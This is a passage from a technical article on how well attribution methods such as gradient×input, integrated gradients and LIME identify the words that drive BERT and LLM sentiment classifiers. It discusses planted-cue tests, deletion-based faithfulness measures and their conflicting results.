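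### Three types of cue and two measures

The researchers planted three types of cue:

- **Single token.** One token makes the text negative and another makes it positive.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also somewhere in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

With the ordered pair, Bastings and colleagues also inserted one token at a time into ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so the model could learn that neither token indicates the label by itself. The label depends entirely on the tokens' joint effect, which makes this a harder test for a map with one score per word.

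Precision at $k$ is the share of the planted tokens that appear among a method's top $k$ words:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap C(x)|}{k}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts, $C(x)$ contains the planted tokens that determine the label of text $x$, and $k$ is the number of those tokens, which is 1 for the single-token cue and 2 for the others. The mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks "zeroa" first and "onea" twelfth, its precision for that text is 0.5 and its rank is 12. A perfect method has a mean rank of $k$.

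The researchers chose the sign of the scores so that a high score means support for the model's prediction. A method that gives the cue a strongly negative score therefore misses it.

### Results on SST-2

The table gives the precision of several methods on SST-2. The gradient-based scores come from the logit, and LIME used 3,000 masked copies of each text. A random ranking has a precision of 0.06 for single tokens and 0.10 for the other cues.

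| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word token (LSTM) or [MASK] (BERT) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
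| Integrated gradients, padding token | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The gradient norm is almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically finds only one of the two tokens in a cue. Gradient×input does well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because it has residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. They did not test this explanation.

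A method that finds single tokens may still fail on pairs. On the LSTM, gradient×input found all the single-token cues in all three datasets, including a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. But its precision for the token in context was only 0.35 on IMDb and 0.68 on the Wikipedia comments. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline reached 0.67 and 0.95 on the same tests, so averaging the gradient along a path can help considerably, though it made little difference on the short sentences of SST-2.

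Text length also matters. On BERT, the gradient norm had its lowest precision, 0.87, with the token-in-context shortcut on IMDb's long reviews. LIME scored 0.77 on the same test.

### The right word at the wrong end

Gradient×input looks even worse on BERT by mean rank. For single tokens on SST-2, its mean rank is 17, compared with 11 for a random ranking, yet it puts the cue first nearly five times as often as chance. The cue must therefore rank very low when it is not first.

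The published figures are enough to estimate how low. If the cue comes first in a share $p$ of the texts and its mean rank is $r$, its average rank in the remaining texts is $(r - p)/(1 - p)$. For gradient×input on IMDb, this gives

$$\frac{106 - 0.59}{1 - 0.59} \approx 257$$

A random ranking reaches a single cue at position 120 on average, which implies texts of about 240 tokens, or somewhat more after BERT splits rare words into pieces. So when gradient×input misses the cue, it usually ranks it near the bottom. The same calculation for SST-2 gives an average rank of about 24 in sentences of roughly 21 tokens before splitting.

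So gradient×input often singles out the planted token on BERT, but gives it a large score with the wrong sign. Ranking words by absolute value would presumably recover many of the misses. Integrated gradients with a [MASK] baseline doesn't show this pattern on SST-2. Its mean rank for single tokens is 2, so its misses must be only a few places from the top.

This may also explain the "eastwood" maps. If BERT's output is very sensitive to the word, the gradient norm will rank it first, while gradient×input may put it at either end of the ranking. The word would then stand out in both maps, and the only real difference would be its sign, which gradient×input gets wrong much of the time on BERT.

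### Why two BERT rows are identical

On BERT, gradient×input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline have the same precision to two decimal places for all three cues on all three datasets, whether integrated gradients uses 100 or 1,000 steps. Their mean ranks differ by at most one place. Bastings and colleagues note that many steps from the zero baseline are no better than one, but they don't explain why.

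BERT's first layer normalization would produce this result. It cancels any change in the scale of its input, so averaging gradients along the path from zero changes only the size of the scores. *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on image transformers, proves a related result for a layer normalization on its own. As the small constant ε in the normalization goes to zero, gradient×input also goes to zero, and so does integrated gradients with a zero baseline and any fixed number of steps.

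The results for probabilities are consistent with this. With a [MASK] baseline, computing integrated gradients from the probability instead of the logit lowers the single-token precision on SST-2 from 0.71 to 0.48. With a zero baseline, the switch changes nothing. If the logit is constant at every step of the path, the slope of the sigmoid is constant too, so it multiplies every score by the same number. On the LSTM, which has no such normalization at its input, the switch lowers the zero-baseline precision for ordered pairs from 0.83 to 0.68.

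But this explanation holds only if the researchers scored the sum of the word, position and segment embeddings, before the normalization. The paper says only that $x_i$ is the embedding vector of the $i$-th token. The tool behind the "eastwood" maps doesn't settle the question either, because the model's own code supplies the embeddings and gradients, as PAIR explains. If the researchers had scored the word embeddings alone, nine identical results would be a remarkable coincidence, so the results strongly suggest that the normalization is the cause, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

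The same normalization could also explain why the mean of the gradient finds the cue so much less often than a norm does on BERT. Layer normalization subtracts the average of a token's 768 numbers. Adding the same amount to all of them therefore has no effect on the output, which means that their derivatives must add up to zero:

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = 0$$

The mean of the gradient would then be zero for every token, apart from numerical error, but the norm would still measure the size of the derivatives.

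Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) found only 12% to 13% of single-token shortcuts in SST-2. Based on their own result, Bastings and colleagues attribute this to averaging over the embedding dimensions. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Bastings and colleagues still found about 41% with the mean of the logit gradient.

### Choosing what stands for a missing word

On BERT, integrated gradients is no better than gradient×input when the baseline is the all-zero embedding, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text. The [MASK] baseline is better for most cues. On IMDb, it raises the precision for single tokens from 0.59 to 0.99. But it doesn't help with the token in context on SST-2, where precision stays at 0.58.

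Padding tokens give erratic results as a baseline for integrated gradients. On SST-2, they give the method its best precision for single tokens on BERT, 0.79, and its worst for ordered pairs, 0.14, barely above chance. Neely and colleagues used a padding baseline when they compared integrated gradients with DeepLIFT on DistilBERT, so an unsuitable baseline may have contributed to the low agreement they found.

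Taking more steps along the path hardly improves integrated gradients. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps made a clear difference only for the token in context on BERT, with a [MASK] baseline and probabilities, where precision on SST-2 rose from 0.37 to 0.48. LIME improves a lot at first with more masked copies. For single tokens in the Wikipedia comments, its precision on BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000, but only to 1.00 with 3,000.

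LIME's results also depend on which token replaces the hidden words. For the token-in-context shortcut on SST-2, its precision on BERT was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with [MASK]. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because [MASK] last appeared in BERT's original training. The unknown-word token also appeared when BERT was trained to classify reviews, both for rare words and for words that the training procedure randomly replaced.

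*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about integrated gradients. Its language model is trained to predict masked tokens at every position, so [MASK] comes to represent the absence of information. Zero embeddings and padding tokens have no such meaning in models trained to predict the next token, as most chatbots are. The paper adds that the path from [MASK] to the actual word passes through states that occur in training. That seems too strong, because most of the path consists of mixtures of the mask and the word, and training includes only whole masks and whole words.

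### How far the results reach

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for checking whether a BERT classifier relies on simple combinations of tokens. The test supports this well, because the gap between 0.99 and 0.29 is large and most of the nine BERT models, one per combination of dataset and cue, show a similar gap. But each figure comes from a single training run, and retraining might reverse small differences, such as the one between LIME (0.77) and integrated gradients (0.71) for ordered pairs.

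The researchers did not test DeepLIFT. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, DeepLIFT's maps of BERT were nearly the same as those of gradient×input, probably because Captum applied DeepLIFT's rule to very little of the network. That version would probably do badly on BERT in this test too. A version with rules for attention and products might do better or worse.

The planted cues are also much simpler than a real shortcut such as a name. An invented token has no meaning except the one the training data gives it, and the rule linking it to a label has no exceptions. "Eastwood" already appeared in BERT's pretraining text. It could be only loosely associated with good reviews, have a different effect next to "directed" than next to "miscast", or matter only when the rest of the review is lukewarm. A method that finds the planted cues may therefore miss a less reliable one.

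The test measures how often a method finds a shortcut that exists, but not how often it raises a false alarm. Every map ranks some word first, even if the model has learned no shortcut. So the gradient norm's 99% precision doesn't mean that its top word is a shortcut 99% of the time. When it ranks "eastwood" first, the developer learns that BERT's output is sensitive to the word in this sentence, but can't conclude that names influence the labels of reviews in general.

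The norm also doesn't show the developer which class the name favours. Even a perfect map of an ordered pair would highlight both tokens whichever came first, so a reader would see which words matter but not that their order determines the label. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps don't show a model's logic or the interactions between words.

The blog post also shows that a few examples can mislead, even when the right answer is known. All four methods rank both planted tokens at the top in one sentence, but they disagree strongly in another sentence with the same kind of cue. Anyone who saw only the first example would conclude that the choice of method doesn't matter.

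### Later tests

Other researchers have since built experiments with known right answers, but they used different methods and models, so none directly tests the ranking that Bastings and colleagues found. *GECOBench* (2024) uses sentences in which only the gendered words determine the label. This guarantees less than the planted cues do, because the correct answer comes from the design of the data, not from a check that the model uses those words. The researchers considered that BERT's existing gender bias might distort the maps, and they retrained different parts of the network to measure the effect.

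*XAI-Units*, a benchmark that also works with large language models, includes a similar test for text. It injects a trigger and supplies a mask that marks the correct answer, so researchers can compare any attribution method against it. They could test the gradient norm this way, because the package accepts user-added methods.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) plants sentiment words instead of meaningless tokens, and it scores a network's internal features rather than words. The researchers edit a sentence, for instance by inserting a sentiment word, and check that the model's output moves in the expected direction. They then test whether the attribution scores pick out the features whose activity changed.

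The measure is the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. After the edit, the researchers also switch off the candidate features one at a time, record how much of the change in output disappears, and check whether these amounts correlate with the attribution scores. This measures how much each feature matters, while the planted-token test measures only the cue's rank.

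The developer who suspects that the classifier relies on names may do better to change the text than to look for a better saliency map. *UNMASK* (2026) automates this approach. A language model proposes surface patterns that might serve as shortcuts and writes each as a test that a program can run on any text. Statistical filters keep the patterns that are reliably associated with a label. The system then removes each pattern with the smallest possible edit and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

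The last step is necessary because an association in the data doesn't prove that the model uses it. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the odds that the second sentence contradicts the first are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. *UNMASK* points out that we can't tell from this figure alone whether a BERT model trained on the data relies on the word.

The developer could do the same with "eastwood" by replacing the name, and nothing else, in many reviews and recording how the logit changes each time. This would show the direction and size of the name's effect, which the four maps of the original sentence could not establish. The developer would need to try several replacement names, since any one of them might have associations of its own.

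## Deleting the highlighted words: what the test measures and why its verdicts conflict

Planted cues give a known answer to check a saliency map against, but the classifiers people want explained rarely contain them. The most common alternative, which can be used on any classifier, is to delete the words a map ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. But published results on film reviews differ on which attribution method is best, and some rank gradient×input and DeepLIFT below a random choice of words.

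### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues defined the two standard forms of the test in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of texts in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class on the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words, such as the 20% that a map scores highest.

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

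Here $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words, and $p(r)$ comes from the highlighted words alone. If the map has found the words that matter, removing them should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only them should lower it very little. A good map therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is confusing, since a low value means that the words do suffice.)

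The two-word classifier, for example, assigns the negative class a probability of 0.73 for "not good", 0.50 for "not" alone and 0.27 for "good" alone.

| Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 | 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 |
| "good" | 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 | 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the ranking of the words, and a map that ranks "not" first does better on both. Gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all rank "not" first when the baseline is an empty text, so they get the same grade even where they give the words different scores. Sensitivity-n instead compares the sums of the scores with the actual changes in output.

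When a map highlights a single word, comprehensiveness is that word's occlusion score, measured in probability. It therefore fails in the same way as occlusion when a review repeats its praise. In the classifier where either of two words of praise is enough to bring the logit to 1, the probability of the positive class is 0.73 with one word or both, and 0.50 with neither. A map that highlights only one of the words has a sufficiency of 0, which is excellent, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is as bad as highlighting nothing. Highlighting both words raises the comprehensiveness to 0.23. The same map can therefore score well on one measure and badly on the other, and this can easily happen in long reviews with many words of praise.

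### Norms do well on tweets, but nothing beats chance on reviews

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ran a deletion test on BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), training each model five times. Two of their three datasets concern sentiment. One contains tweets of about 20 tokens. The other, labelled "IMDB" in their tables, is much smaller than the usual IMDb dataset. It has 1,399 training reviews and 199 test reviews, with an average length of 835 tokens.

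They judged the maps by five criteria:

- Agreement with the words that people had marked as important.
- How well the scores predict the model's confidence.
- Faithfulness, measured by deletion.
- Whether networks that process a text in similar ways get similar maps of it.
- Whether texts that one network processes in similar ways get similar maps.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced the top 10% of the words with mask tokens, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. They measured classification performance at each step and computed the area under the curve. The paper's formula describes a drop in performance, but lower figures are better in the table, and their size is consistent with the area under the performance curve itself. A low figure therefore means that performance fell quickly.

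The study includes only one of the three methods, gradient×input. The researchers combined the numbers within each embedding in two ways, by the mean and by the L2 norm.

| Method | BERT, tweets | CNN, tweets | LSTM, tweets | BERT, reviews | CNN, reviews | LSTM, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, norm | 39.3 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 49.1 | 49.0 | 36.2 |
| Gradient×input, norm | 37.0 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 36.0 |
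| Gradient×input, mean | 55.5 | 64.5 | 48.7 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 43.6 |
| LIME | 42.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 59.1 | 44.4 |
| Occlusion | 52.2 | 61.2 | 48.7 | 69.0 | 59.9 | 45.0 |

On tweets, the norms of the gradient and of gradient×input did best or nearly best for every network. Taking the mean instead of the norm worsened gradient×input's score on BERT from 37.0 to 55.5, close to the 56.5 of a random ranking. Many papers mention the choice between norm and mean only in passing.

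On the long reviews, however, a random ranking scored 49.3 and BERT's best map scored 49.1, with a standard deviation of about 9 across the training runs. So the test gives no evidence that any of these maps of BERT was better than chance. The LSTM's lower figures don't show that its maps were more faithful, because its curve started much lower. Its F1 score, a measure of classification performance, was only 0.57 on unmasked reviews, compared with 0.86 for BERT.

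The other criteria sometimes favoured different methods. LIME, occlusion and sampled Shapley values predicted the model's confidence best. Atanasova and colleagues had expected this because these methods change the text and record the model's confidence. Averaged over all five criteria, a gradient-based method came first or second for every network and dataset. The researchers recommend gradient-based methods and call LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling "considerably less faithful".

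### The figures for IMDb

Lu and colleagues collected results from earlier studies that suggest the opposite. All the figures below are for the full IMDb dataset. The last column comes from a test in which researchers deleted words and retrained the network.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Remove and retrain (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
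| LIME | 0.32 | 0.06 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.13 | 35.1 |
| Plain gradient | 0.11 | 0.25 | 25.4 |
| Gradient×input | 0.06 | 0.33 | 16.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.39 | – |
| Random words | 0.04 | 0.29 | – |

LIME scores best on both deletion measures, and gradient×input is barely better than chance on one and worse than chance on the other. The retraining test covers fewer methods, but it ranks the three gradient-based ones in the same order.

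The first two columns come from *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), by Pruthi and colleagues, who used BERT-base. In their main test, a student model gets a teacher model's explanations as extra training material, and a method scores well if the student then imitates the teacher better. On IMDb, according to figures that Lu and colleagues collected, students scored 91.5 with random explanations, 91.95 with either LIME or gradient×input, 92.7 with DeepLIFT and 93.1 with integrated gradients. LIME, which had a large lead in the deletion test, did no better than gradient×input here. In a similar test by Fernandes and colleagues (2022), gradient×input scored slightly higher than integrated gradients (83.27 to 82.99).

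The retraining figures come from *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021), which used RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. The network and the procedure both differ from those of Pruthi and colleagues, so the 35.1 for integrated gradients can't confirm their 0.17, although both figures make integrated gradients look better than gradient×input.

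Gradient×input's poor score may not conflict with the tweet results. If Pruthi and colleagues ranked words by signed sums, their 0.06 corresponds to the mean version in the study by Atanasova and colleagues, which was also close to chance on BERT. The planted-token experiments suggest why the signed version could do worse than random words on sufficiency. On BERT, gradient×input often ranked the decisive token near the bottom, so a sufficiency test would remove it, while a random selection would sometimes keep it.

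LIME's results are harder to reconcile. LIME hides words, as the deletion tests do, which should give it an advantage. Yet Atanasova and colleagues found that it did worse than the gradient norms on both sentiment datasets. Their reviews were several times longer than typical IMDb reviews, and LIME needs more masked copies when there are more words to score. Atanasova and colleagues also measured whether the predicted labels stayed correct, while comprehensiveness measures changes in probability. Deleting the words a map highlights could lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.60 in every review without changing any labels. Resolving the conflict would require comparing the methods on the same trained network, with the same rule for combining embedding numbers and the same way of deleting words.

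### Texts with holes in them

Even such a comparison would face an objection from Hase, Xie and Bansal's *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). A classifier is trained on complete reviews. If a map highlights "drags" and "superb" in "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", the test gives the classifier "The plot, but the acting is". Training does not determine how the classifier should respond to such a fragment. The prediction may change because the missing words mattered or because the fragment is unlike the training reviews, and comprehensiveness alone cannot distinguish these causes.

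Comparing each map with random deletion helps, because random deletion also leaves gaps in the text. But deleting some words may disrupt a sentence more than deleting others. A map that highlights verbs and conjunctions may break up the sentences more than one that highlights adjectives, and so get a higher comprehensiveness score even if the classifier relies on the adjectives.

The same problem affects occlusion and LIME, because both attribution methods depend on how the network responds to incomplete texts. If BERT reacts oddly to a missing word, LIME may score that word as important, and the deletion test may then confirm the score.

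### Retraining after each deletion

One reply is to retrain the network after deleting the words, so that texts with missing words become normal input. Madsen, Meade and colleagues mask the words a method ranks highest throughout the dataset, retrain the network and measure its performance, then repeat this with more words masked. If the method has found important words, performance should fall faster than with random masking. The figures of 35.1, 25.4 and 16.9 summarize the area between the performance curves for the method and for random masking.

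The researchers compute a new map after each round because language is redundant. Suppose a classifier relies on "superb" and ignores "moving", which tends to appear in the same reviews. A faithful map highlights "superb". Once that word is masked, the retrained network can learn to use "moving" instead, and its accuracy hardly falls. If the researchers kept the original map, the test would wrongly count it as unfaithful. Computing a new one lets them mask "moving" in the next round as well.

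However, this means that the test evaluates a series of maps, each for a different network, instead of the original network's map. A developer who wants to know whether the highlighting in one review is accurate gets only an indirect answer. The masks can also reveal the label. If a method tended to highlight the opening words of positive reviews and the closing words of negative ones, a retrained network could learn the label from the positions of the masks. Its performance would stay high, making the method look worse than it is.

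Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Masking in steps of 10% requires about ten more training runs for each method and dataset, and more if researchers repeat each run to average out random variation.

Madsen and colleagues applied the test to four attribution measures on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and LSTMs with attention. They found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, contrary to earlier evaluations of image networks and of attention. Integrated gradients' lead for RoBERTa on IMDb is therefore weak evidence that it would lead for any other classifier.

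### Training the classifier to accept masks

The other reply is to prepare the classifier before the test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), a follow-up to the retraining study, adds masked texts to a language model's fine-tuning data, so the model needs no retraining during the test. The researchers then mask the 10% of a review's words that the saliency map ranks highest, compute a new map of the remaining words, mask the next 10%, and continue until every word is masked. At each step, a separate statistical test called MaSF checks whether the masked text still resembles what the model has learned to handle. The saliency method passes if masking by its maps lowers performance more than masking words at random.

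This removes the main weakness of retraining, because the same network is used for the predictions, the maps and the test. It also works on a single review. The paper argues that occlusion is valid only for a network trained this way, since occlusion relies on masked inputs.

The test requires a classifier trained with masking, so an auditor who receives an ordinary BERT classifier has to modify it first. Masked training may also change what the network relies on, because training on reviews that often lack their most telling word encourages it to learn from the others. A good result for integrated gradients on the modified classifier therefore might not apply to the ordinary one. The researchers also recompute the map at every step, so the later steps provide little information about the first map, which is the one a reader would normally see.

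*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends masked training from this last stage to the initial training on general text. It splits faithfulness into two conditions. *Validity* requires that the network has trained on the kind of altered text that the test uses. *Agreement* requires that the scores predict the effect of an alteration. If the logit actually changes by $\Delta f$ and the scores imply a change of $\widehat{\Delta f}$, then

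$$|\Delta f - \widehat{\Delta f}| \le \xi$$

for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. Training on masked text provides validity, but not agreement. In the product network, for example, no amount of masked training would make the gradient×input scores for "not good" add up to the true change in the logit, unless it also changed the network. This approach is also the most expensive, since it means building a new language model, in this case on more than a trillion tokens of text.

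### Comparing the maps of two networks

Ding and Koehn (2021) use a test that deletes no words. Lu and colleagues describe it as giving the same text to two different networks and measuring how consistent a method's explanations are. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text, integrated gradients scored 0.239 and the plain gradient scored 0.160. The comparison does not include gradient×input or DeepLIFT.

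The consistency test removes no words, so it avoids the problem of strange fragments. But consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. Two networks can make the same prediction for different reasons, and faithful maps should then differ. A method that always highlighted the longest words would give identical maps for any two networks and get a perfect score. The consistency result for integrated gradients therefore measures something different from its comprehensiveness score of 0.17, although both put it ahead of the plain gradient.

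### How much text the test keeps

Researchers now run deletion tests on language models that have no separate sentiment classifier. The prompt contains the review and an instruction to answer only "Positive" or "Negative", and the attribution methods score each input token by its contribution to the answer's logit. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tested all three methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using 2,000 IMDb reviews and 2,000 SST-2 sentences.

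They started from "soft" versions of the two measures, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024. Instead of keeping or deleting a fixed share of the words, the soft test uses each word's score $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. For sufficiency, it keeps the word's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. For comprehensiveness, it removes the embedding with probability $s_i$. The test then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance $H$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

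$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

$H_0$ is the distance when all the embeddings are zero. Higher is better for both measures.

Huang and Chan noticed that the results depend on the average size of the scores. On IMDb with Llama, random scores kept 80 tokens per review, while integrated gradients kept 18, gradient×input 19 and DeepLIFT 20. Soft sufficiency was higher for random scores, at 0.132 against 0.086 to 0.089 for the three methods, presumably because the model received four times as much of the review.

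Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that the average score equals a target $\pi$. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.16, which are the squares of the first three. The rankings are the same, but the original test keeps 1.8 words on average with the first map and 1.22 with the second. If $\pi$ is 0.6, the correction does not change the first map and takes the square root of the second, which makes the two maps identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

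| Measure | Model | Reviews | Gradient×input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Llama | IMDb | 0.570 | 0.585 | 0.574 | 0.551 |
| Sufficiency | Llama | SST-2 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.588 | 0.549 |
| Sufficiency | Mistral | IMDb | 0.484 | 0.463 | 0.482 | 0.401 |
| Sufficiency | Mistral | SST-2 | 0.439 | 0.451 | 0.437 | 0.317 |
| Comprehensiveness | Llama | IMDb | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.404 | 0.412 |
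| Comprehensiveness | Llama | SST-2 | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.306 | 0.312 |
| Comprehensiveness | Mistral | IMDb | 0.496 | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.420 |
| Comprehensiveness | Mistral | SST-2 | 0.384 | 0.435 | 0.384 | 0.466 |

All three methods beat random scores on sufficiency every time, but on comprehensiveness they lose in three of the four comparisons. Redundancy could explain the difference. A few highlighted words may be enough for the model to recognize a positive review, but removing them leaves plenty of other evidence.

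The table doesn't show a consistent order among the three methods. On sufficiency, integrated gradients is the best for Llama on IMDb and the worst on SST-2, while for Mistral it is the worst on IMDb and the best on SST-2. Gradient×input and DeepLIFT never differ by more than 0.004. As with BERT, this may reflect how the software implements DeepLIFT more than any underlying similarity between the methods. On a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters, integrated gradients led the other two on both measures and both datasets, but its comprehensiveness was only slightly better than chance.

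The results also depend on whether the model recomputes its attention weights for the shortened text, as a language model normally does. When Huang and Chan instead kept the weights from the full text, all three methods rose above random scores on comprehensiveness for Llama on SST-2 (between 0.519 and 0.524, against 0.504). For Mistral, they stayed below random scores, by a wider margin than before.

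In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) also tested Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb. They set the embeddings of selected words in the review to zero and left the rest of the prompt intact. Their combined score is the probability of the correct answer when only the top words remain, minus its probability when the top words are removed. Random rankings scored 1.49, gradient×input 1.69 and integrated gradients 11.12. They did not test DeepLIFT. Most of integrated gradients' lead over random rankings comes from the test that keeps the top words, where it reached 92.41 against 85.93. Removing its top words left a probability of 81.29, not much lower than the 84.44 after random removal. The ranking agrees with Huang and Chan's for this model and dataset, but the gap between gradient×input and integrated gradients looks much larger.

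### "Very little positive"

Huang and Chan also show sentiment classification maps that mark the top 10% of tokens for each method. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention scores at each layer. In a positive sentence, it marks "engrossing" and "never boring". In a negative IMDb review, it marks the whole phrase "very little positive", while other methods tend to mark "positive" or words next to it.

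A reader would probably find the map with the whole phrase more plausible, because "positive" alone suggests the wrong label. But the model might have predicted "Negative" because of other sentences in the review, in which case none of the highlighted words would matter much. A more informative test would delete "very little" and leave "positive" in place. If the probability of "Negative" hardly changed, the map with the whole phrase would be less faithful to the model, even though it looks more sensible.

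Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness scores for both models, but the researchers chose the number of layers separately for each model and dataset, using whichever setting did best on the measures they reported. The three older methods had no comparable tuning.

### Filling the gaps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, varied what takes the place of the missing words. They keep the 20% of tokens that a map ranks highest and either delete the others or replace them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, leaving out tokens that indicate a label. The second option preserves the length of the text, although the result is still not normal English. They measure how much of the prediction survives:

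$$\text{retention} = \frac{p(\text{kept words}) - p(\text{empty text})}{p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{empty text})}$$

They then do the same for 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of these selections that the map beats, so a map no better than chance should win about 50% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60% faithful and one below 50% anti-faithful.

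Their worked example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives the positive class a probability of 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one. If a map highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" and the other words disappear, the probability is 0.72 and the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If random words fill the gaps, the probability is 0.61 and the retention is 0.39. The win rate drops from 92% to 68%, for the same two words. (The paper labels the second result "weakly faithful", although 68% is above its own threshold for "faithful".)

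The experiments cover seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and use 500 texts from each dataset. They include attention weights and a gradient score that the paper does not define further. They do not include any of the three methods by name. The table gives the win rates for attention in percent.

| Model | SST-2, deleted | SST-2, filled | IMDb, deleted | IMDb, filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
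| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 56.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 80.5 |

On the short sentences of SST-2, deleting words usually gives a more favourable result than filling the gaps. On IMDb, filling the gaps gives the more favourable result for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a badly damaged text. For Llama 3.1 on IMDb, attention scores 52.5% with one method, which is close to chance, and 75.3% with the other, which is clearly informative. Across all four datasets, switching methods moved 5 of 28 results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty set for positive evidence. The largest gap between the methods, 44 percentage points,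 was for Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Masking, the usual choice for BERT, distorts the test even more on a model trained without mask tokens. In a trial of GPT-2 on 100 SST-2 sentences, attention had a win rate of 59.8% when the test deleted the other words and about 13% when it replaced them with unknown-word or padding tokens, although the model and the maps were the same.

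Comparing maps with random selections also revealed failures that a raw score would have hidden. With deletion on SST-2, the gradient score had a win rate below 50% for five of the seven models. In several sentences, the gradient score for Llama 3.1 was highest on an opening "a" rather than on adjectives such as "gorgeous". In those sentences it did worse than every random selection, however the researchers handled the gaps left by deleted words.

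Integrated gradients appears only in a smaller experiment on BERT, because it needed too much memory for the larger models. On SST-2, its sufficiency score was 0.492 (higher is better here), behind LIME at 0.617 and ahead of the gradient score at 0.394. On IMDb, the gradient score came first at 0.519, followed by LIME at 0.182 and integrated gradients at 0.149. Pruthi and colleagues, also using BERT-base on IMDb, had found that LIME had the best sufficiency, followed by integrated gradients and then the plain gradient. The two groups trained their own classifiers and calculated sufficiency differently, and either difference could explain why their rankings disagree.

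Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for at least two ways of handling the gaps and treating any difference as uncertainty about the map. For prompted models, the prompt's wording should probably vary too. Across five versions of the SST-2 prompt for GPT-2, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. The gradient score came within three percentage points of attention in two versions and led by almost 12 points in another.

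## Maps of the same text from retrained and randomized networks

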